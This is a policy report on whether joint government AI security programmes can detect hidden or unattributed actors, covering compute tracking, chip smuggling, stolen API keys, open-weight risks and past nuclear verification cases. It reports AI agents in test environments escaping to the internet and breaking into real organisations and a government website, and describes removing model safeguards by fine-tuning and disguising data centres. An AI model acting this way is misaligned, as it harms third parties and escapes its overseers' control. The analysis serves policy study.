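# Can coordinated government AI security programmes reduce the risks from undisclosed actors?

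## Who are the undisclosed actors, and why might one government fail to find them?

An undisclosed actor is a state, organisation, person or AI agent whose existence, activity or identity is unknown to those at risk. Most oversight of artificial intelligence starts from a known party, such as a company that publishes its models, a data centre with an address or a hacking group that intelligence agencies have followed for years, so it does not cover undisclosed actors. One proposed remedy is a coordinated programme, a standing arrangement in which several governments share information, check one another or act together on AI security. How much such a programme can achieve depends first on whether the actor's existence, activity or identity is unknown.

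Sometimes the activity itself is undisclosed. The owner of a secret data centre is a hidden actor, and investigators have to search without knowing whether there is anything to find. In other cases people have noticed the act but don't know who did it. An unidentified intruder in a bank's network is an unattributed actor. Here investigators start from evidence at the scene and attempt attribution, which means establishing who carried out or ordered the act, and with what confidence. A hidden actor can become an unattributed one. For example, a spy who reads a ministry's mail for a year is hidden until somebody detects the intrusion, and then unattributed until somebody identifies the spy.

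### What it takes to build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights". During training, computers repeatedly feed the model vast amounts of text and other data, compare its predictions with the data, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After that, the weights stay fixed. Running the model, called inference, means using those weights to compute an answer to a user's request. An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps with little supervision.

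Training and inference both need compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The leading data centres of mid-2024 held about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI projected that the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee would hold 1.4 million in 2026.

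Electricity use rises with the number of chips. A site with 20,000 chips draws about 30 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, according to figures in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026). Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* shows that the largest single training run now draws more than 100 megawatts, about twenty times what GPT-3 needed in 2020. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts an entire site, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware alone, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego.

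Those are the needs of companies that build new models from scratch and serve them to enormous numbers of people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest for inference for around a billion users. Somebody who wants only to run a copy of a finished model, or to adapt one with a little extra training, needs a tiny fraction of that. Somebody who buys access over the internet needs no AI chips. A search for large buildings will therefore find only some undisclosed actors.

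### Why open-weight models leave no usage logs

How a developer releases a model determines who holds the records of its use. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, so every request goes through them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the developer can then check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and cut off offenders. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Users run it on their own machines, so their requests never reach the developer.

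Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, acknowledge that after releasing an open-weight model, a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. The admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They also point out that a company can keep a model closed and open it later, but cannot recall it once it is open.

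The safeguards inside the model often fail, so they don't make up for the missing logs. A user can fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning train it a little further, until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of text models that people have altered in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, without the closed model's developer seeing them do it.

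Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and modify, so the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Defenders can also run the same models on their own infrastructure to look for flaws and respond to attacks. Even when the developer has no log, an attacker who rents chips to run the model leaves a customer record with the cloud company, and the victim's network may keep traces of the attack.

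### Four kinds of undisclosed actor

The largest undisclosed actor would be a state running a secret AI project. This is also the hardest kind to illustrate, because a project that stayed secret would appear in nobody's records. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* describes a hypothetical case in which a state hides 20,000 chips behind the electricity meter of a big industrial plant that already averages at least 150 megawatts, so the extra 30 megawatts look like ordinary factory load. Several such sites could share one training run.

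Governments might agree to limit the most powerful training runs because they think the resulting systems could cause a catastrophe, and one of them might continue anyway. That government would gain an advantage over those that complied and bring back the risk of catastrophe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats well-resourced states as the main threat to any such agreement, though this follows from its assumption that states will be involved in the major AI projects of the future.

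A secret project leaves traces. A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' documents, infrared satellite images and social media posts among the evidence that might reveal a hidden one. Insiders may also talk. However, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is easier than hiding it in the sea or in a mine, because the equipment arrives in ordinary shipments and the staff attract no attention.

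Private groups can assemble compute too, from smuggled or unregistered chips. The cases that Epoch AI has collected from investigative reporting on the Chinese market include six older A100 chips linked to a college student and 4,800 chips linked to someone identified only as "Mike". Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Much of this trade presumably meets ordinary commercial demand, but outsiders cannot tell which chips are bought for other purposes.

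A malicious group with untraced chips has the compute to modify the largest open models, which is one of the two things most people lack. If it removed a model's safeguards, it could use the model to attack a utility or a bank, or to develop a biological weapon. Kyle Chan describes both dangers in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. The evidence for finding these chips is mostly commercial: customs declarations, sale contracts, payments and photographs of chips for sale.

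An attacker who uses somebody else's model under a false identity does not need their own chips or building. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and extorts its owners, had taken AI access keys from their victims (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). An attacker then used one stolen key for about three weeks to target other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. Looking up the key's owner would have identified a victim instead of the attacker.

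Undisclosed actors can also use false identities to mislead the public. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that used the company's models and hid behind invented journalists and a fake think tank.

The harms in this group range from theft and extortion to espionage and propaganda. The evidence consists of account records, prompts, payment details and network addresses held by the model provider, and whatever the attacker left on the victim's machines. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, investigators lose the provider's evidence. Investigators also used to infer from an attack's sophistication that a well-funded state was behind it. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal, because it has seen lone operators sustain campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a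 year earlier.

An undisclosed actor can also be an AI agent whose operator does not know what it is doing. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. The tests asked Claude to break into fictional companies on a sealed network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs Claude models reached the internet and broke into three real organisations, in one case extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data.

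The earliest of these intrusions dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July, and the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Nobody had meant to attack anyone, so an intelligence agency would have had no plot to uncover and no suspect to watch. The test logs were unusually good evidence because they recorded each step, including the reasoning that the models wrote out, but nobody read them for about three months. The damage was modest this time. The fear is that a more capable agent with access to something more important than a company database could go unnoticed in the same way.

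### Why one government sees only part of the picture

The United States is, in principle, well placed to watch most of this alone. It hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Scher and Thiergart themselves accept that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead. Washington could then govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while.

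That argument applies to building new frontier models, and it depends on the controls holding. It has little bearing on open weights already in circulation or criminals with stolen keys. Even for chips, the American view has gaps. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, but the chips are then widely dispersed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that public information ties 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to an owner, and that further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may know more than is public. But economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese compute as a lower bound because so little reliable information is available.

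Customs records show the same problem. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, and Epoch says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. But neither country's records look odd alone, so a government would have to compare the two sets to notice the gap.

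A government that knows who owns a chip may still not know who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. A smaller and less reputable customer can do the same, perhaps through an intermediary, with the data centre in one country, the customer in another and the payment passing through a third.

Attacks spread the evidence across still more governments and companies. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an espionage operation, which it links to Russia, against more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with others in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. Each victim's government could see at most the intrusions in its own country, while Anthropic, a private company in the United States, held the prompts that connected them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat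 intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

Undisclosed actors can also move. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users seek out whichever country's AI systems have the loosest restrictions. Strict rules in one country then push some activity elsewhere, where that country's government sees less of it. For this reason, Chan wants the United States and China to adopt common safety guidelines. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, doubts that two countries are enough, because AI spreads so cheaply, and argues for a wider multilateral framework. Zheng is surely right about attackers who need only a laptop and a downloaded model. Projects that need tens of thousands of chips have far fewer possible hosts, and an agreement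 among a few governments would cover more of them.

### What a coordinated programme can do

Governments in a programme can share information, which lets them match a log from one country with a victim report from another. They can use evidence, rather than trust, to verify that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. They can also act together, for instance by tightening export rules at the same time, so that a smuggler shut out of one port does not just move to another.

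These functions suit different actors. Verification applies mainly to states, because criminal gangs have signed no agreements, although governments could check whether partner states police the chips and data centres in their own territory. Shared information helps most where an act has left evidence in several places. It can also prevent retaliation against the wrong country. Chan describes a group that attacks one country and makes the attack look as if it came from another, and proposes an emergency line between Washington and Beijing so that they can establish the source before either retaliates.

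A coordinated programme reduces risk if it makes a harmful act less likely, gets it found sooner or limits its damage, compared with each government working alone. Meetings, declarations and data exchanges are easy to count but are weak evidence of this. In the cases above, the stolen key worked for about three weeks, and the first of Claude's unnoticed intrusions went undiscovered for about three months. A programme that cut such intervals to days would succeed on speed even if it prevented nothing. One that drove a smuggling ring from one member's territory into a neighbour's would fail, even if the first member's statistics improved.

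The test is fairly easy to apply to unattributed actors, because there is an incident with a date and losses. It is much harder to apply to hidden actors. If a programme searches for secret data centres and finds none, there may be none, or the search may be poor. If it finds more each year, either the searchers have improved or the problem has grown.

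## What do today's joint programmes do about hidden actors?

As of December 2026, four arrangements between governments come closest to a coordinated AI security programme: a network of public testing institutes, a joint warning from five intelligence partners, an alert channel between the United States and China, and a declaration on AI supply chains. None of them publicly commits its members to look for a secret data centre, an unregistered developer or anyone else who has not come forward, but some provide a basis for a future search.

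### The evaluation network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was set up in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has wider aims and takes part partly to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

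The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly exchange know-how. In February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions, and in July they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It guides outside testers, such as a firm that a bank hires to check a model before the bank uses it. The tester first decides what the test is for and defines the ability to measure, then chooses an existing set of questions and checks that it measures that ability. Next, the tester adjusts the prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, which is called capability elicitation. Finally, the tester runs the test, often with another AI model marking the answers, and checks the logs for errors.

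The guide has no legal force, and it leaves out the tests most relevant to dangerous users: red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards; tests of AI agents; and studies of how much a model adds to what a person could already do with an internet search. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will turn to agents next. It also describes the Canadian institute's proposal for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold test material on weapons and hacking, and techniques for defeating safeguards. That is sensible for public reports, since the withheld material would help an attacker.

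All of this requires a model to test, so it can't cover models the institutes don't know exist. The network's methods can still help indirectly. An institute can download an open-weight model and measure its abilities, which gives governments an idea of what a hidden user could do with it. If the institute elicits those abilities poorly, governments will underestimate that user. Even with good measurements, they won't know who has the model.

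### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026, its members' cybersecurity agencies warned in a three-page statement that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. Daily Maverick's *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026), a Reuters report, found the statement light on details. Most of it repeated standard advice, such as fixing faulty software quickly and keeping systems off the internet unless they need to be connected. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI to find their own weaknesses sooner.

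Standard advice works even against attackers whom nobody has identified, because once a company has patched a flaw, neither known nor unknown gangs can use it. But the statement does not require anyone to patch anything, and it contains no information about who the attackers might be.

The statement is also poor evidence of what the five governments do in private. Intelligence agencies look for secret programmes as part of their job, and the five governments have shared intelligence for decades, so they are very likely looking for hidden AI projects. This work doesn't deserve much credit, though, because the public cannot tell how hard they are looking or what they have found.

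### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Each side announced these political commitments in its own statement. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). China calls the planned talks an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue.

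In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government would also use the channel to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has publicly explained who will staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what the recipient should do.

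It is unclear whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But on the eve of the summit the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, and Bessent had described the leaders' meeting as a way to advance it. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, and there is no clear public evidence that specialists from the two countries held a working session.

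By contrast, the two armed forces have a working group on crisis communication, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) gives the group's purpose as avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. The group is separate from the AI channel, but it shows that the two governments can maintain modest contact.

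The incident channel is of limited use against hidden actors because a government can only report what it knows. No official could have reported the Claude intrusions during the months when nobody had noticed them. A government running a secret project would know about it but have strong reasons not to report it. The channel is more useful once somebody has noticed an attack but does not know who is behind it. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

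### The San Francisco Declaration

In mid-November 2026 the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, an accord on protecting AI technology and its supply chains. The US State Department lists ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Financial Times counted nine, a figure that EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeats. The Financial Times list omits Singapore, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, but an account from early December still gives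 the number as ten.

The accord is very broad. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says the accord's "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how as well as the parts and machines that produce them. Its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, transport, energy, communications and digital platforms. The State Department has proposed five working groups, one of which would deal with technology security and resilience. But the signatories have so far agreed only on principles and ways of working, with no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export regime.

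Helberg expects information to flow about parts of the supply chain that depend too heavily on one supplier or country, which is different from information about suspicious buyers. A government could map all of its dependence on Chinese rare earths without learning who bought a crate of smuggled chips. The signatories have also promised to protect AI technologies more strongly where illegal acquisition or transfer could give another state a military or intelligence advantage. Chip smuggling fits that description, so the technology-security group could take it up if its members wanted to.

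The closest that today's joint programmes come to searching for hidden actors is a proposed $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. If inspectors there looked for AI chips, they could find shipments that no government had known about. The small news site Bureaucracy Times mentions the project and a proposed $250 million fund in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), and asks how governments would pay for these plans and monitor them.

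Another problem is that the declaration's ten signatories do not include Malaysia or China, the two countries whose mismatched customs records were a possible sign of smuggling. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has not signed either, though it belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led initiative behind the declaration. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find the initiative non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States.

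Chinese officials and newspapers make a harsher complaint. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the supply chain in the name of security. Beijing has an interest in making this complaint because it wants to buy the chips. But an accord aimed at reducing dependence on China is also a poor basis for asking China for its customs data, which would matter most for finding hidden buyers on the Chinese market.

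In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its purposes include promoting safe and fair AI. In a statement, the chair of a conference held at the same time called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The organisation is too new to have a record in any of these areas.

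### Why powers over known developers stop there

Governments can demand far more from a company they know about. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

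The American rules are formally looser. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework, under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Even so, the government can evidently act quickly against a company it knows about. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July.

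None of these measures works on a developer that officials cannot identify. Officials cannot calculate a fine based on turnover without accounts to inspect. A market ban has little effect on a group that sells nothing, and a secret project never reaches the release date that would start a 30-day review. Registration has the same weakness because only honest developers register. The rules also don't reveal everything about known developers. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers these companies' internal testing.

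Access to known developers can still help governments find unknown actors. Anthropic and OpenAI found the stolen access key and the invented journalists by examining records of their own customers' activity. A government with a right to such records could pass leads to others, and the proposed AI threat-sharing centres would organise this. Sharing leads this way would help only with closed models, because developers of open-weight models hold no such records.

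| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | What passes between members | Does anyone look for hidden actors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network | Nine countries and the EU | None; voluntary guidance | Testing methods and open questions | No; testers need a model to test |
| Five Eyes statement | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | None; advice | A public warning; intelligence in private | Not in the statement; the extent of secret work is unknown |
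| US–China dialogue and channel | US and China | Political commitment without a formal AI agreement | Planned: incident alerts and testing practices | No; the sender must already know of the incident |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten governments, or nine by the first press count | Political commitment; no common control list or binding export regime | Planned: information on weak points in supply chains | Not yet; proposed cargo checks in Panama come closest |
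| EU and US powers over developers | Each acts alone | Binding in the EU; voluntary access plus export orders in the US | Nothing automatic; companies give information to one government | No; officials must be able to name the company |

### How many countries share AI warnings at all

The World Internet Conference's report, led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, includes an index of how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Thirteen are high-income countries, eight are upper-middle-income, and three are poorer. The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped into 22 indicators, and graded each country on every indicator from S (the best) to D. They counted laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026, and actions such as exercises or enforcement since January 2024.

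One indicator covers the sharing of risk information across borders, and it rests on four questions:

- Does the country's computer emergency team belong to an international or regional network of such teams?
- Has the country signed an information-sharing or joint-action arrangement with another country that explicitly covers AI?
- Has it issued a joint AI safety or security notice with foreign institutions?
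- Has it taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario?

A country gets an S if it has an exercise, an agreement and a joint notice. It gets an A for an exercise plus either an agreement or a joint notice, and a B for any one of the three. A country that only belongs to an emergency network gets a C.

Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries sampled, or seven at most, reached S or A, which the researchers treat as "relatively stable arrangements". The index gives one grade for notification, agreements and exercises together, so it does not show how many countries have each. More than half of the countries reached S or A for taking part in international bodies and standards work, but only about a quarter did for reporting incidents and near misses.

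The low figure probably understates how much sharing takes place. A country needs an exercise to get an A, so one with a good sharing agreement and many joint warnings would still get a B. The index excludes general cybersecurity agreements that do not mention AI, although officials would surely use them in an emergency. It also does not count secret intelligence sharing, which leaves no public evidence. The cut-off date came before both the US–China channel and the San Francisco Declaration.

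On the other hand, the index sets a low bar for quality. A single joint notice is enough for a B, so a government could earn that grade by signing a document like the Five Eyes statement and doing nothing else. None of the 130 questions covers whether a government looks for unregistered developers or undeclared data centres, so a country could score perfectly on all 22 indicators even if a secret training run were under way nearby. The report also leaves out military AI, where a state would be most likely to hide a project.

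### Groundwork or a substitute?

On the public evidence, governments have spent two years agreeing on how to measure models and warn one another without identifying the people they should fear most. A case from June 2026 shows how little the new arrangements would add even when an incident is known. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Australia and the United States both belong to the evaluation network, the Five Eyes and the San Francisco Declaration. But the network works on test methods, the Five Eyes statement gives general advice, and the declaration covers supply chains. The one new channel designed for AI incidents connects Washington with Beijing, so an American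 official who wanted to alert Canberra would presumably have used cybersecurity contacts that predate these arrangements.

Defenders of the present approach reply that shared methods and contacts have to come first. Kelly and his co-authors argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hold back even those. The argument is reasonable. If American analysts spotted what looked like a secret data centre in China and had no contact they trusted, they would have to choose between ignoring it and accusing Beijing on weak evidence. Common testing methods also matter, because governments that cannot agree on what a model can do are unlikely to agree on whether a hidden copy of it is an emergency.

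The reply works best for attacks that somebody has already noticed, where a known contact and an agreed report form could save days. The World Internet Conference recommends common reporting fields, named contact points, criteria for raising the alarm and deadlines for answering. It cites a multinational exercise the World Health Organization ran in April 2026, which tested how information and staff would move in a disease outbreak. Governments could run a similar exercise for an AI incident at little cost, and it would quickly show whether the contacts respond.

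The reply is much weaker for actors that nobody has noticed, because most of the current groundwork serves other purposes. Better benchmarks do not help find a hidden data centre. A search would need customs officers who compare records, analysts who study power use and satellite images, and an agreed way to follow up suspicions. Proposed treaties on AI development would include some of this, but no such treaty is in force. Of the existing arrangements, only the technology-security group under the San Francisco Declaration has a remit that could easily cover such a search.

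A first attempt also would not need every government to take part. Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to both the evaluation network and the declaration. They could begin by comparing their own export and import records for AI servers. This would miss servers that passed through other countries, but it would not require a treaty or China's permission.

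## How did earlier international regimes fare against hidden programmes?

Governments have been looking for secret weapons programmes and anonymous criminals for decades, with mixed results. In the five cases below, routine inspections of declared sites exposed none of the hidden activity. The breakthroughs came from spies, satellites, defectors and police hackers. Formal rights of access still mattered because they let outsiders check tips and act on them.

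### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance, which before 1991 it did mainly by auditing the nuclear material that each government had declared. Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year and saw only two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site.

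Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium, or raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used to make a bomb. Iraq held nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had imported some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted the rest at home while making phosphate fertiliser. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), Iraq also secretly produced and separated plutonium in facilities that the agency was already monitoring, though Thorne puts the amount at only six grams.

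After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear-weapons material and to admit inspectors, even to undeclared sites. Iraq first replied that it had nothing to declare. When the first team arrived in May 1991, it found bombed buildings that someone had stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that description.

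National intelligence agencies then supplied information the inspectors lacked. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, enrichment machines that the United States had long since abandoned.

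The second team tracked the magnets to a military camp and arrived unannounced. While guards blocked the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began.

Uncovering the rest of Iraq's nuclear programme took much longer. Iraq denied working on a weapon until October 1991, and it released much more information only after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By December 1998 the IAEA had a coherent account and had dismantled the programme. The 2003 invasion went ahead even though inspectors had returned beforehand and thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme,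 as Kelley (2023) recounts in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* from his own time as an inspector.

The IAEA's lasting response to Iraq was the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts this voluntary agreement must tell the agency more about its nuclear work and let inspectors visit places beyond its declared facilities. Inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working (NTI, 2021). They can also take environmental samples, which can reveal nuclear work through the microscopic particles it leaves behind.

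In theory the agency could already demand "special inspections" of suspect places. Kelley says it has been reluctant to do so, with only two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks it has lost the right through disuse. A formal demand can set off a diplomatic crisis, so the agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which the host can present as voluntary. If an AI agreement allows challenge inspections, made at short notice and on suspicion, but nobody uses them in ordinary times, using one in a crisis may look like an accusation.

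The protocol's coverage is still incomplete. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive inspection agreements had the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. In most of the others, it could confirm this only for material that governments had declared. Many of these countries have little or no nuclear industry, which makes the gap less alarming. Still, 27 years after the protocol was approved, the world's best-developed inspection regime could not rule out hidden nuclear work in more than half of the countries it covers.

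### Fordow

Iran did not apply the Additional Protocol in 2009. Its known enrichment plant, at Natanz, was under IAEA surveillance. On 21 September, Iran told the agency in a letter that it was building another at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the United States, Britain and France revealed the site publicly, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. The timing suggests that Iran knew they were about to reveal it.

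IAEA inspectors saw every part of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant a month after Iran disclosed it. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes a facility with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium gas, though Iran had not yet installed any. The layout matched detailed design information that several member states had given the agency. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that scientists thought 3,000 centrifuges could produce enough material for about one bomb a year. Iran said it wanted a reserve in case its enrichment plant at Natanz was bombed. That fear was reasonable, since American aircraft bombed both plants in June 2025, but it does not explain why Iran hid Fordow from the IAEA.

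Iran said work at Fordow began in the second half of 2007, but commercial satellite images narrowed the start to between June 2006 and June 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*. The date mattered because Iran had agreed in 2003 to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one, then stopped honouring that promise in March 2007. The IAEA considered the promise still binding, so Iran was in breach even if work began when it said.

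Construction at Fordow therefore stayed hidden from the agency for between just over two and just over three years. Iran planned to open the plant in 2011, so other governments had about two years to respond before it could enrich uranium. The discovery was a success in the sense that it came before the plant could do harm.

The discovery also made the IAEA less confident that Iran had no other secret plants. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports that Iran's envoy threatened to end voluntary cooperation when the agency's board rebuked Iran that November. The 2015 nuclear deal set new limits and gave inspectors more information. The United States later left the deal, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra inspection measures.

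### The Khan network and the BBC China

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's enrichment programme, ran a private network that sold nuclear equipment and bomb designs to at least Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network avoided controls by spreading its work across several countries, so that no single country had to see a complete order. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, it sent sensitive parts to countries with weak export laws, including Malaysia and South Africa, under false end-user documents, then secretly shipped them on. Smugglers of AI chips use much the same method today.

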